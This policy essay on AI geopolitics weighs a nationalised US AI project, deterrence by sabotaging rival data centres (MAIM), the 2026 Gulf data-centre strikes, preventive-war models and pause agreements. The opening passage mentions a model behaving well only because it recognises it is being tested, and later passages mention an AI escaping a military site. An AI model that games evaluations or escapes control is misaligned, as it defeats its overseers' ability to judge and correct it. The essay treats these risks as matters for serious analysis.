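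Nuclear regulators can set a numerical standard for such arguments, and reactor designers have to show that a large core meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an advanced AI model, which may behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses would probably be necessary because the science may not be ready before the models are. A project that followed these rules honestly could be stopped for months or years.

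### Whether a state racing to win would stop

The people in charge would decide whether the rules had any force. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding authority and fill it with civilian technical experts. That would help, but a president with the power to dismiss members could replace them with people who would vote to continue the project. The project's secrecy would make this easier, since few outsiders would know that the board had objected.

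The reason for the takeover also matters. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Managers hired for that purpose would see every month of delay as a failure. They would also know less about their Chinese rivals than they wanted, and could always imagine a secret project about to overtake them.

The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it continued after its first justification had gone. Its scientists began work because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that the Germans were nowhere near one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to finish, and by then it had built the factories and was close to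 success. An AI project could also outlast its justification, particularly since it would keep producing useful models.

Still, a government trying to win the race would also want to stay in control of its AI. No president would knowingly let an AI system escape from a military site, and officers accept strict safety rules for nuclear weapons even though these slow them down. A state project would therefore probably use its emergency halts when a model visibly misbehaved. OpenAI did much the same in September, despite strong commercial reasons to continue.

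A government would be much less likely to pause for long because the evidence of safety was inconclusive. People would disagree about the danger, while the lost months would be obvious to everyone. The Trump administration has shown little patience with such caution from private companies, and owning them would not by itself change its view. A more cautious government could use a single project well, but a law letting it stop training at separate companies could provide much of the same benefit with less risk of concentrating power.

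Congress would have the most influence over a takeover before authorising it, while the president still needed its money and votes. It could make funding depend on the board's approval at each checkpoint and protect board members from dismissal as far as the courts allow. Once the project was running in secret and ahead of its rivals, legislators would find it much harder to add these conditions.

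## Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their projects

If the United States merged its AI developers into one national project, China could try to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and could warn in advance that it would. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) bases a strategy on such threats and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplied developers with training data.

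Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* points out that the case for deterrence by sabotage makes two claims. It predicts that powerful states will threaten or sabotage any rival that races towards superintelligence, and it advises governments to make this standoff more stable because it is the safest path available. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the advice is bad.

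### From fear to deterrence

States might threaten sabotage because they fear, as Katzke and Futerman described, that a rival's superintelligence would cancel their nuclear deterrent. The rival's promise to use this power peacefully would do little to reassure them, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. Even the rival's allies might therefore want the project stopped.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the most likely route to dominance is fully automated AI research, an extreme form of recursive self-improvement that they call an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks has said that no state should cross certain lines, such as having thousands of AIs do research without people. Rivals would watch chips, data centres and the work of leading scientists to detect such a project early.

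A state that saw a rival cross the line would begin with covert interference. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down.

A government that expects rivals to sabotage its AI project has less reason to seek dominance, since it would spend billions on something that others would probably wreck. If both sides reason this way, neither tries, and each can use its threat to demand inspections of the other. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that governments tell one another what would provoke an attack, and that they build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

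This kind of deterrence depends on governments being afraid enough to act. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if America alone builds superintelligence. One reason for doubt is that even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads could still deter an attack. Another is Chinese scepticism about larger language models.

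### Stopping a project instead of avenging an attack

The name invites a comparison with nuclear deterrence, but the two work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | Signs that a rival is making a bid for AI dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Delays or wrecks the project |
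| What the defender must know | That an attack has happened, and who launched it | How far the rival's research has got |
| What keeps it stable | Weapons that survive a first strike | Projects that stay visible and easy to damage |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. Suppose a strike costs I to launch and has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, and the enemy does damage D in return if it fails. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 1, D is 100 and the chance of success is 10%, the prize has to exceed 910. Doubling the damage raises this to 1,810, so the threat of greater damage makes a first strike less attractive. The paper finds no such protection in a race to AGI, because the winner would be too powerful for anyone to punish. MAIM is meant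 to solve this problem by having rivals threaten the leader while it is still vulnerable.

Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He argues that the Cold War superpowers avoided direct war because neither could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier objected that a state might not know who had sabotaged it.

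Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the nuclear comparison was only a teaching aid. They argue that the victim does not need to identify the saboteur, because the prospect of anonymous sabotage also makes a bid for AI dominance less attractive. That is true, but they also want states to use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government that mistakes sabotage for a technical fault, or blames the wrong country, will miss the warning.

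### Watching a rival's progress

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a state could make in judging its rival's progress. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and prompt a needless attack. Or they might not notice that China had found a better way to design models until it was too late.

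Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less than American developers, partly because of better methods, so counting its chips would not have revealed how good the model was. But R1 moved DeepSeek closer to the leading developers, not far ahead of them. A bid for superintelligence would probably need many more chips, which would be harder to hide.

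Even good intelligence would produce false alarms if a state relied on it for long. If each month there were a 5% chance of the evidence wrongly pointing to a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one false alarm over two years would be 71%. Officials could ask for confirmation before acting, but waiting would be dangerous if the alarm were real. Each side might also fear that a false alarm was about to lead the other to strike. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

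Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He argues that a state cannot credibly threaten to attack when a rival crosses a line unless it can detect the crossing, which requires inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology anyway and that most developers are easy to spy on. This resolves the circularity better for China than for America. American developers are poorly protected against state hackers, while Arnold thinks Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate. China would therefore start out knowing more about American projects than America knew about Chinese ones, which makes American threats less credible and American false alarms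 more likely.

Spying also creates a risk of theft, because an agent who can report on a model's progress may be able to steal the model. Barnett and Scher, also of MIRI, write that under a similar regime, which they call Threat of Sabotage, projects would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to observe and disrupt. It is hard to see how a developer could aim for that level of security, or why a government would allow it.

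### Where the line falls

Automated research is a difficult line to enforce because developers approach it gradually. Abecassis compares the problem to salami slicing, in which an aggressor takes steps so small that none seems to justify a response. A model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and developers can improve it further after training. Even developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities, so a foreign government is unlikely to be able to.

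Events since then support Abecassis. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and no government is known to have treated any stage of this automation as a reason for sabotage. Rivals may have thought this was still far from full automation. But if they accept this much automation, it is unclear why they would not accept slightly more.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which flies aircraft near NATO countries and would probably send them further if it knew that nobody would shoot at them.

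These examples involve distinct acts that everyone would recognise as hostile, such as hackers causing a blackout or a drone flying over Poland. A company that automates a little more of its research each month does nothing so obvious, and it can truthfully say it is trying to write software more cheaply. Ambiguity may still make a government cautious, but here it also makes it easier for each side to believe it has done nothing wrong.

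Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Satellites and trade records can reveal a lot about both, and attackers would have more time to act. But an earlier line would also stop much useful AI along with dangerous AI. The United States is already far past any such line, so it would have to give up existing capacity, which it seems unlikely to do under threat.

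### How much time an attack would gain

Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI projects are easy to damage. Frontier developers use billions of dollars' worth of equipment in data centres so large and hot that they would be difficult to put underground. Powerful states could also interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a determined state but not stop it. If someone interferes with a training run, the developer can go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other, and both have usually continued, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which sabotage halted AI development, though he admits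 the sample is small.

Sabotage can delay a project without stopping it. Suppose a country is 12 months of work away from superintelligence, and its rival carries out two successful attacks a year, each delaying the work by three months. The country makes six months of progress a year and finishes in two years instead of one. The rival would need four successful attacks a year to stop it. Barnett and Scher worry that attacks would become rarer as each side used up its methods and strengthened its defences.

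Mazarr doubts that physical attacks would work either. Each country has hundreds of targets, and he thinks neither side could hit them all without nuclear weapons. He may be setting the standard too high, since an attacker would only need to destroy enough of the largest sites to delay a frontier project. Even that would require major strikes on the territory of a nuclear power.

In the same 2025 critique, the RAND researchers asked why a state should be deterred if the worst that sabotage can do is take away its project. A state that gives up its project voluntarily loses about as much and has no chance of winning. Suppose winning is worth 20 times what the project costs, and sabotage only wastes the money. The project is then a good gamble unless sabotage works more than 95% of the time.

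If a failed bid for superintelligence also brought a penalty as bad as winning would be good, sabotage would have to work only about 48% of the time to deter a state from trying. But the rival would then be threatening more than the AI project, which Abecassis considers much more likely to lead to an uncontrolled war. If states really see superintelligence as a matter of survival, sabotage alone will not deter them, and a penalty large enough to do so might start a war.

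Hendrycks and Khoja concede part of this. They say MAIM can be useful even if a rival races on, because the rival will have to spend money and time on defences and may choose less risky methods of development. A rival that refused every request for openness would also reveal its intentions. The claim that MAIM can slow a race by force is more modest and more believable than the original claim that no power would dare to make the attempt.

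Barnett and Scher define a country's breakout time as the time it would need to advance secretly beyond permitted levels. Even a powerful attack is useless unless rivals notice, decide and act within that time. If spies took eight weeks to confirm a breakout and leaders took another four to agree on an attack, a country with a breakout time of ten weeks would succeed.

Abecassis thinks that automated research might get beyond rivals' reach in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, getting from automated research to superintelligence takes months to years. Delaney observes that MAIM needs a pace in between, because rivals cannot react if progress is too fast, and the leader may never get far enough ahead to frighten them if it is too slow.

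States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres or chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. That would not be enough if models could already automate AI research, because even a small number of chips might then be dangerous. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might have to delete those models, but they admit that deletion looks difficult to prove.

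### Keeping the response limited

A ladder of responses is supposed to prevent a dispute over AI from becoming a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with small attacks and negotiate before going further. Barnett and Scher suggest adding more steps to avoid sudden jumps in severity, and making clear that strikes would target data centres, not cities.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if defences against hacking and covert sabotage became very good, states would have to rely on threatening missile attacks to deter rivals, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security, which a government may want for other reasons, could therefore make a confrontation more violent.

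The country under attack would also have reasons to retaliate. Data centres used for AI often serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces too, so its leaders might see an attack on an AI project as the start of a wider war. Nuclear weapons also protect a country pursuing such a project. No two nuclear powers have fought a major direct war, and China would have to weigh the risk of starting one before firing missiles at American soil.

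Delaney still thinks there is about a 60% chance that China, if it feared disempowerment, would delay American AI by at least six months, and about a 60% chance that America would then back down. Multiplying these by the original 70% gives roughly 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance of a delay of six months or more. By Delaney's own definitions, that chance should be 42% (70% of 60%), and 25% is the chance that China causes such a delay and America then backs down. All three estimates are personal judgements, and Delaney says that others disagree on many particulars.

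In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the continuing American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Within six months the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to deter them. The war had many causes besides the nuclear programme, but it makes Iran a poor example of limited escalation.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

The war with Iran also produced the most serious known attacks on data centres. In early March, Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, damaging buildings and cutting off power. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

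Six months after the attacks, Amazon's Bahrain operation was effectively offline, and the company said it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. It had no date for completing repairs. But it said most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

A frontier developer might recover in the same way if it had enough spare chips elsewhere. That would be harder than moving ordinary business software, which can run almost anywhere, because a large training run needs a great many of the best chips working closely together. Outsiders also have to treat early accounts of the damage with caution. DW reported that the investigative group Bellingcat had found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drone strikes.

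In April Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video promising the "complete and utter annihilation" of OpenAI's planned $30 billion campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure (The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). By September OpenAI had still not signed a lease there, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The danger may have discouraged the company, but the report does not establish why the deal had stalled.

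The threat does not seem to have restrained the United States. In July, a few weeks after a ceasefire, Iran accused it of bombing a nuclear plant under construction. Iran said it had responded by destroying Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles. *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026) notes that Amazon had moved its operations out in April, so the missiles can have done little further harm to its customers.

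Both sides were attacking data centres by then. They had hit at least five since the fighting resumed, including a Tehran bank's, according to a CNN count relayed by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *美伊战事新变化*, 2026). The Revolutionary Guard had also published a list of 29 targets that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle sites. By October, Hall's *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026) was describing similar attacks in Russia and Ukraine.

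None of these attacks is a good test of MAIM. Iran wanted to hurt the American military and economy, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its drones and missiles hit commercial cloud sites in small Gulf states during a war that had already begun, which is little guide to what would happen if China hit a data centre in Texas in peacetime. No government is publicly known to have attacked a data centre to slow a rival's AI research, so there is little evidence that such attacks would deter anyone.

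The Gulf attacks make one part of the argument more plausible. Delaney listed the lack of precedent as a reason to doubt that China would ever strike AI infrastructure, but governments have now shown they will treat commercial data centres as military targets. Governments may also respond by making data centres harder to hit. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that by September the Emirates were considering underground data centres, despite the difficulties that Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

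### Resilience as an alternative

Much of the new writing in 2026 proposes replacing MAIM instead of repairing it. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. America would also watch Chinese progress closely, keep up its own, and prepare to withstand an attack by dispersing and protecting its data centres and holding capacity in reserve. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar in a paper for RAND, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster as AGI arrives, whatever course that takes, without restricting the pace of progress.

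*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) focuses on rivals' fears. If the United States could make other countries more confident that it would not trample them, that alone might keep them from starting a war. Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself in advance, because the usual international pressures would no longer work once it was dominant.

Amazon's experience in the Gulf gives some support to the case for dispersal, since customers with copies elsewhere could move. Mazarr's larger argument depends on superintelligence arriving in many small, uneven steps, so that no country gets a sudden, complete advantage. He acknowledges that a single decisive threshold would change this. Amodei's claim in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer makes such a threshold harder to dismiss, though faster progress could still come in small steps.

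Resilience also does little to slow a reckless project. Dispersing and protecting a country's data centres would make it safer from attack, but would also make it harder for rivals to stop that country if it were about to lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that a hidden, heavily protected race would lead to panic, while Mazarr thinks the fear of attack would cause the panic. He is probably right if progress is gradual, and states then have little reason to threaten one another over it. If progress is sudden, sabotage may come too late, and spare data centres will not protect a country that loses the race.

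## How each option changes a rival's reason to strike

A rival's threat to sabotage an AI project deters nobody unless the rival would carry it out. A government can make an attack more or less attractive by pausing the project, guarding it or taking it over. A simple condition with invented numbers helps to compare these effects. Let π be the chance that an attack would stop the project, D the harm the rival expects if the project succeeds, and C the harm it expects from retaliation, in the same units as D. The rival strikes when πD is greater than C.

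With π at 0.6, D at 100 and C at 40, the rival prevents 60 units of expected harm and loses 40 units by attacking, so it strikes. If the developer hardens its data centres and π falls to 0.3, an attack prevents only 30 units, so the rival does not strike.

Hardening does less to discourage attacks when the rival risks little by trying. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that a state with almost nothing to lose from an attack has little reason not to try it, even if it will probably fail. If the rival can hack the project anonymously and expects to lose only 5, a 6% chance of success is enough to make the attack worthwhile. But an operation small enough to deny may also be too small to stop a large project.

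### When the window is about to close

Hardening data centres takes time, and a rival that sees it coming may decide to strike first. Suppose the project has a 30% chance of failing by itself within a year, and the rival loses 100 if it succeeds. Attacking loses the rival another 40, and the attack fails 40% of the time. If the rival strikes at once, its expected loss is 68, because the project still has a 70% chance of succeeding if the attack fails. If the data centres will be just as exposed next year, the rival can reduce its expected loss to 56 by waiting and striking only if the project survives.

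Now suppose the developer will have hardened its data centres by next year. Striking will no longer be worthwhile by then, so a rival that waits faces a 70% chance of losing 100. That is an expected loss of 70, slightly worse than the 68 from striking now. Hardening the data centres can therefore provoke an attack before the work is finished, even though it would prevent one afterwards.

Both governments would prefer a deal to a war. The leader could promise not to exploit its future strength, and in return the rival could leave the project alone. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why such a deal can fail even when both sides are rational and understand each other perfectly. In the paper's model, states A and B bargain over the same issues every year. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and will rise to p₂ next year and stay there. A can then demand more,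 and B will have to give way. A would promise now to demand less later, but nobody can enforce that promise.

B therefore attacks this year if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where c is B's cost of war and δ is how much B values next year relative to this one. Suppose δ is 0.9, A's present chance of winning (p₁) is 50%, and B's cost of war equals the value of holding everything in dispute for a year. B then attacks if it expects A's chance next year (p₂) to be above about 57%. This is the commitment problem behind preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. B may attack even if it doesn't expect A to attack later, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger.

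Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to challenge Austria in the Balkans, but it would have had good reason to break that promise once it was stronger. He thinks this made Germany's leaders more willing to risk a war, though he does not think it was the only cause.

An American president could sincerely promise never to use superintelligence to coerce China, but could not bind a successor to that promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the approach of superintelligence and concludes that such commitment problems add significantly to the risk of war. Powell (2006) argues that pre-emptive attacks, which a state launches because it thinks its enemy is about to strike, also involve a commitment problem.

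Nuclear weapons weaken the argument by making war so destructive. With the figures above, B values a 50% chance of winning everything in dispute for good as much as having it all for five years, because B discounts later years. A can give B one of those five years without a fight by letting it have everything this year. If war would do B more damage than the other four years are worth, B never attacks, however strong A is going to become. The formula no longer applies at that point, because A cannot demand more than everything. Fearon doubts that AI will make war between nuclear powers any less destructive. In his chapter of the 2025 volume, he argues that AGI will not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear forces or block a nuclear attack. Even an enormous advantage in industry and conventional weapons would not make it safe to invade North Korea. If Chinese leaders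 agree, D is much smaller than supporters of a race to superintelligence suppose.

But D depends on what the rival's leaders believe, and they may disagree with Fearon. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to make big claims to investors.

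### What each option does to the condition

The table gives invented values for several options. Every row except the first changes something that a government could influence.

| Situation | π | D | C | πD | Does the rival strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed project, no pause | 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| Inspected pause | 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 30 | No |
| Declared pause that the rival only half believes | 0.6 | 75 | 40 | 45 | Yes |
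| Hardened data centres, visible progress | 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 30 | No |
| Hardened data centres, hidden progress | 0.3 | 150 | 40 | 45 | Yes |
| State project that only raises the cost of retaliation | 0.6 | 100 | 80 | 60 | No |
| State project that is also concentrated and alarming | 0.8 | 120 | 80 | 96 | Yes |

A pause the rival can see lowers D, because a stopped project will not soon produce a decisive advantage. If π and C stay the same, D only has to fall below 67 to remove the rival's reason to strike, so the pause does not have to end the rival's fear completely.

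Announcing a pause achieves little by itself. In Fearon's analysis, a rival learns nothing from a statement that a government can make without giving anything up, since a government with something to hide would say the same. A pause is more convincing if it leaves expensive chips idle, or if Congress has written it into law and the president would suffer politically for breaking it. Suppose a genuine pause would lower D to 50, while a secret project behind it would keep D at 100. The rival then has a reason to strike if it thinks the chance of deception is more than one in three.

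A secret project would be hard to attack while the rival didn't know where it was. If the rival found it, it would have a target and proof that the other government had lied, and it would be less likely to believe that government's next promise.

A rival may also prefer to attack before a pause ends if the paused country keeps building data centres, because it can foresee a jump in that country's AI abilities when training resumes. Fearon notes that a rising state sometimes has reason to limit its own strength to avoid being attacked. In the 18th and 19th centuries, great powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. A paused country could similarly stop adding data centres, though it would give up some of its lead in compute.

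Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Mueller, argues that the main danger is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. A long pause would prolong that uncertain period. This is a reasonable objection to a pause that nobody can check, but inspections would reduce the uncertainty she worries about. A faster race would also leave governments less time to find out what their rivals had built.

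Security lowers π, but it also hides progress, and a rival that cannot see that progress may assume the worst. When π is 0.3, the rival strikes if D rises above 133. Hardening therefore no longer prevents an attack if the secrecy makes the project seem a third more dangerous.

Preventing theft can also give a rival more reason to strike. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal the technology and put it to better use. In that case, sabotage would damage research that China hoped to copy. If America kept out Chinese spies and stopped distillation, China would lose its easiest way of catching up, and an American success would look more threatening. This drawback doesn't justify leaving model weights unguarded.

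Mueller observes that a state cannot be both as well protected as possible and vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. But some measures avoid this conflict. Spare data centres and good backups lower π without hiding anything or threatening anyone, which is part of the appeal of Frelinger and Mueller's proposed strategy. Better tools for tracing hackers raise C, because a rival can no longer count on staying anonymous.

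Nationalisation changes all three quantities. An attack on a state project under military guard is closer to an attack on the state itself, so the rival should expect harsher retaliation. If C doubled to 80 and nothing else changed, the rival would hold back. But a merged project also puts researchers and chips in fewer places, which makes it easier to cripple than today's large and varied American industry. Rivals may also see the merger as a bid for dominance. In the table's last row, these two effects outweigh the harsher retaliation.

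Katzke and Futerman say a race to superintelligence might not provoke an attack if rivals did not understand how important superintelligence was, did not know about the project, or believed they could still win. A national project that Congress had debated and funded would rule out the first two. If merging its developers gave America a much longer lead, rivals would also be less likely to believe they could still win. Katzke and Futerman also think a rival might expect to keep a limited attack from turning into a nuclear war, so C could be lower than American officials assume.

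A government can also try to deter its rival by preparing to sabotage it, as MAIM recommends, but this gives the rival another reason to strike first. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Root (2026) studies this problem with a series of game models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes reduces stability. When Root adds dangers that threaten both sides, such as misuse and misalignment, the two may have grounds to cooperate.

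### A threat from a state that has stopped

A state that has paused might protect its pause with the same threat, warning that it will sabotage any rival that carries on. Stopping first could make this warning more credible. Suppose a state that is still racing expects a rival's success to do it 60 units of harm, allowing for the chance that it wins instead. It expects retaliation to do 45 units, including damage to its own frontier project. An attack with a 50% chance of working would prevent an expected 30 units of harm but bring 45 in retaliation, so the threat is a bluff.

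Once the state has paused, it has no project that could overtake the rival's, and the rival's success would do it 100 units of harm. It also has less to lose from retaliation against its AI work, so C might fall to 35. An attack would then prevent 50 units of harm to the state and cause it 35. Mueller makes the related point that a state losing the race might gladly let both sides wreck each other's projects, much as a chess player gives up a rook to take a queen.

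Pausing also makes it easier for a rival to accept a demand to stop. A rival has little reason to comply if the state making the demand is still racing, because that state would then win. A state that has already paused can offer the rival safety in return, as long as the rival believes it will not restart.

But the threat would weaken as the pause went on, because the rival would have newer models to find and repair flaws in its defences, while the paused state's hackers would be working with older models. If π started at 0.5 and fell by three percentage points a month, an attack would stop being worthwhile after five months. The paused state would then have its own deadline and might attack before it passed.

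A government that has paused would have an easier option than attacking, because it could start training again. A rival may reasonably doubt that the government would risk war with a nuclear power to stop a project it could compete with. A threat to attack is more believable from a state with no hope of catching up, but such a state will often have weaker means of sabotage.

Even successful sabotage would only delay China. If America stopped completely with a six-month lead, and its sabotage halved the speed of Chinese research, China would catch up in 12 months instead of six. America would have to keep attacking throughout, and China could respond by attacking American data centres or by moving its research somewhere safer. The threat of sabotage might help to protect a short pause while the two governments negotiated, but it could not make a pause of several years safe.

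In 2026, American proposals for intervention did not require America to stop its own AI development first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends an exercise to work out in what circumstances and how America might try to block a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends that the government prepare to steal the technology if China develops AGI first. Yet it argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which weakens the case for such a risky intervention.

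The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a monitoring site, says the report suggests strikes and that critics widely considered the idea reckless. The headline is blunter than the report's recommendation to hold an exercise, but officials in Beijing could easily read the report the same way. When a country discusses such attacks while its own developers keep working, its rival will probably conclude that it wants to win the race rather than have everyone stop.

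### What happens in games

Nobody has seen governments make these decisions with superintelligence close, so researchers ask people to role-play them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants play senior American officials advising the president. They first learn from intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

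The participants disagreed about what to do largely because they disagreed about D. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Others put safety first and were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Because everyone played an American official, the exercise could not test how China would react.

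In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, four teams usually play, representing countries such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments sometimes turn to military action against the leader when they see themselves falling behind. This fits the theory of preventive war, though it does not show how often real governments would do the same.

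TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The simulation is weak evidence that chip controls make war more likely, because that judgement came from the moderator rather than from the Chinese team's actions.

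A government that paused its AI research while hardening its data centres could confuse a rival. Its officials would see the guards and backup sites as protection for the pause, but the rival might think they protected a secret project. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a similar misunderstanding in a closed-door crisis simulation between Chinese and American participants, which did not involve AI. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

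Games can reveal misunderstandings like this, but they are a poor way to estimate the chance of an attack. Rich Girven of RAND says its two-hour exercises are meant for preparedness, not prediction. League and Dawson warn in War on the Rocks (2026) that players' backgrounds bias the results in ways that are hard to measure, and that games encourage people to act when real officials might do nothing. A player who orders a missile strike also risks nobody's life, so C feels smaller to them than it would to a president.

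Having too few runs is a further problem. Even if the players behaved exactly as real leaders would, six runs of a game could all end without an attack when the true rate was almost 40%. An exercise like the one CNAS recommends could compare a version in which America had paused with one in which it had not, with Chinese participants playing the Chinese team. But if pausing cut the rate of attack from 40% to 20%, researchers would need about 80 runs of each version to be reasonably confident of detecting the difference.

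## Turning one country's pause into a shared one

A country that offers a conditional pause, which ends if its rivals refuse to join, has little time to win their agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that America could pause alone for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In that time the American government would have to get an answer from China, check whether it was true and decide whether to continue the pause.

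### An offer with a deadline

Eisenhower's 1958 offer to stop nuclear testing had roughly this form, but nobody has tried it with AI. If America made the offer, a conditional pause would need at least these steps.

| Step | What happens | What each side must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | America stops certain work, names the rivals that must match it and sets a date | China must see that large American training runs have stopped |
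| Deadline | China stops too, or America resumes | America must see whether Chinese developers have really stopped |
| Declaration | Both countries list their AI chips and data centres | Both must see whether the lists are complete |
| Routine checks | Inspectors visit, and each side answers the other's questions | Both must see what the listed chips are doing and look for unlisted ones |
| Resumption | One side restarts after a breach, or both raise the limit together | Both must see the evidence of the breach, or the test results that justify a higher limit |

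America's lead limits how long it can spend turning its own pause into a shared one. Suppose America has a six-month lead, stops completely, and gives China two months to reply. It also wants to keep two months of its lead in case the deal collapses. If China promises to stop but secretly continues at full speed, America has only two months to find out and react.

America could gain time by slowing down at first instead of stopping. On Parrack's figures, its developers could hold their lead with about 29% of their research compute, as long as nothing leaked. Washington would then have four months instead of two to catch a cheat. But a slowdown that preserves America's lead is less likely than a stop to convince Beijing that the offer is serious.

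A government that secretly broke the pause would struggle to continue at full speed, because it could not hide its whole AI industry. If China secretly used a tenth of its research chips, it would progress at about a third of the normal speed under the square-root rule, so it would need about a year to make up four months. With a hundredth of its chips, it would need more than three years. Inspectors therefore don't have to find every chip, as long as they can keep any secret project small. The rule may no longer hold once AI does most of the research.

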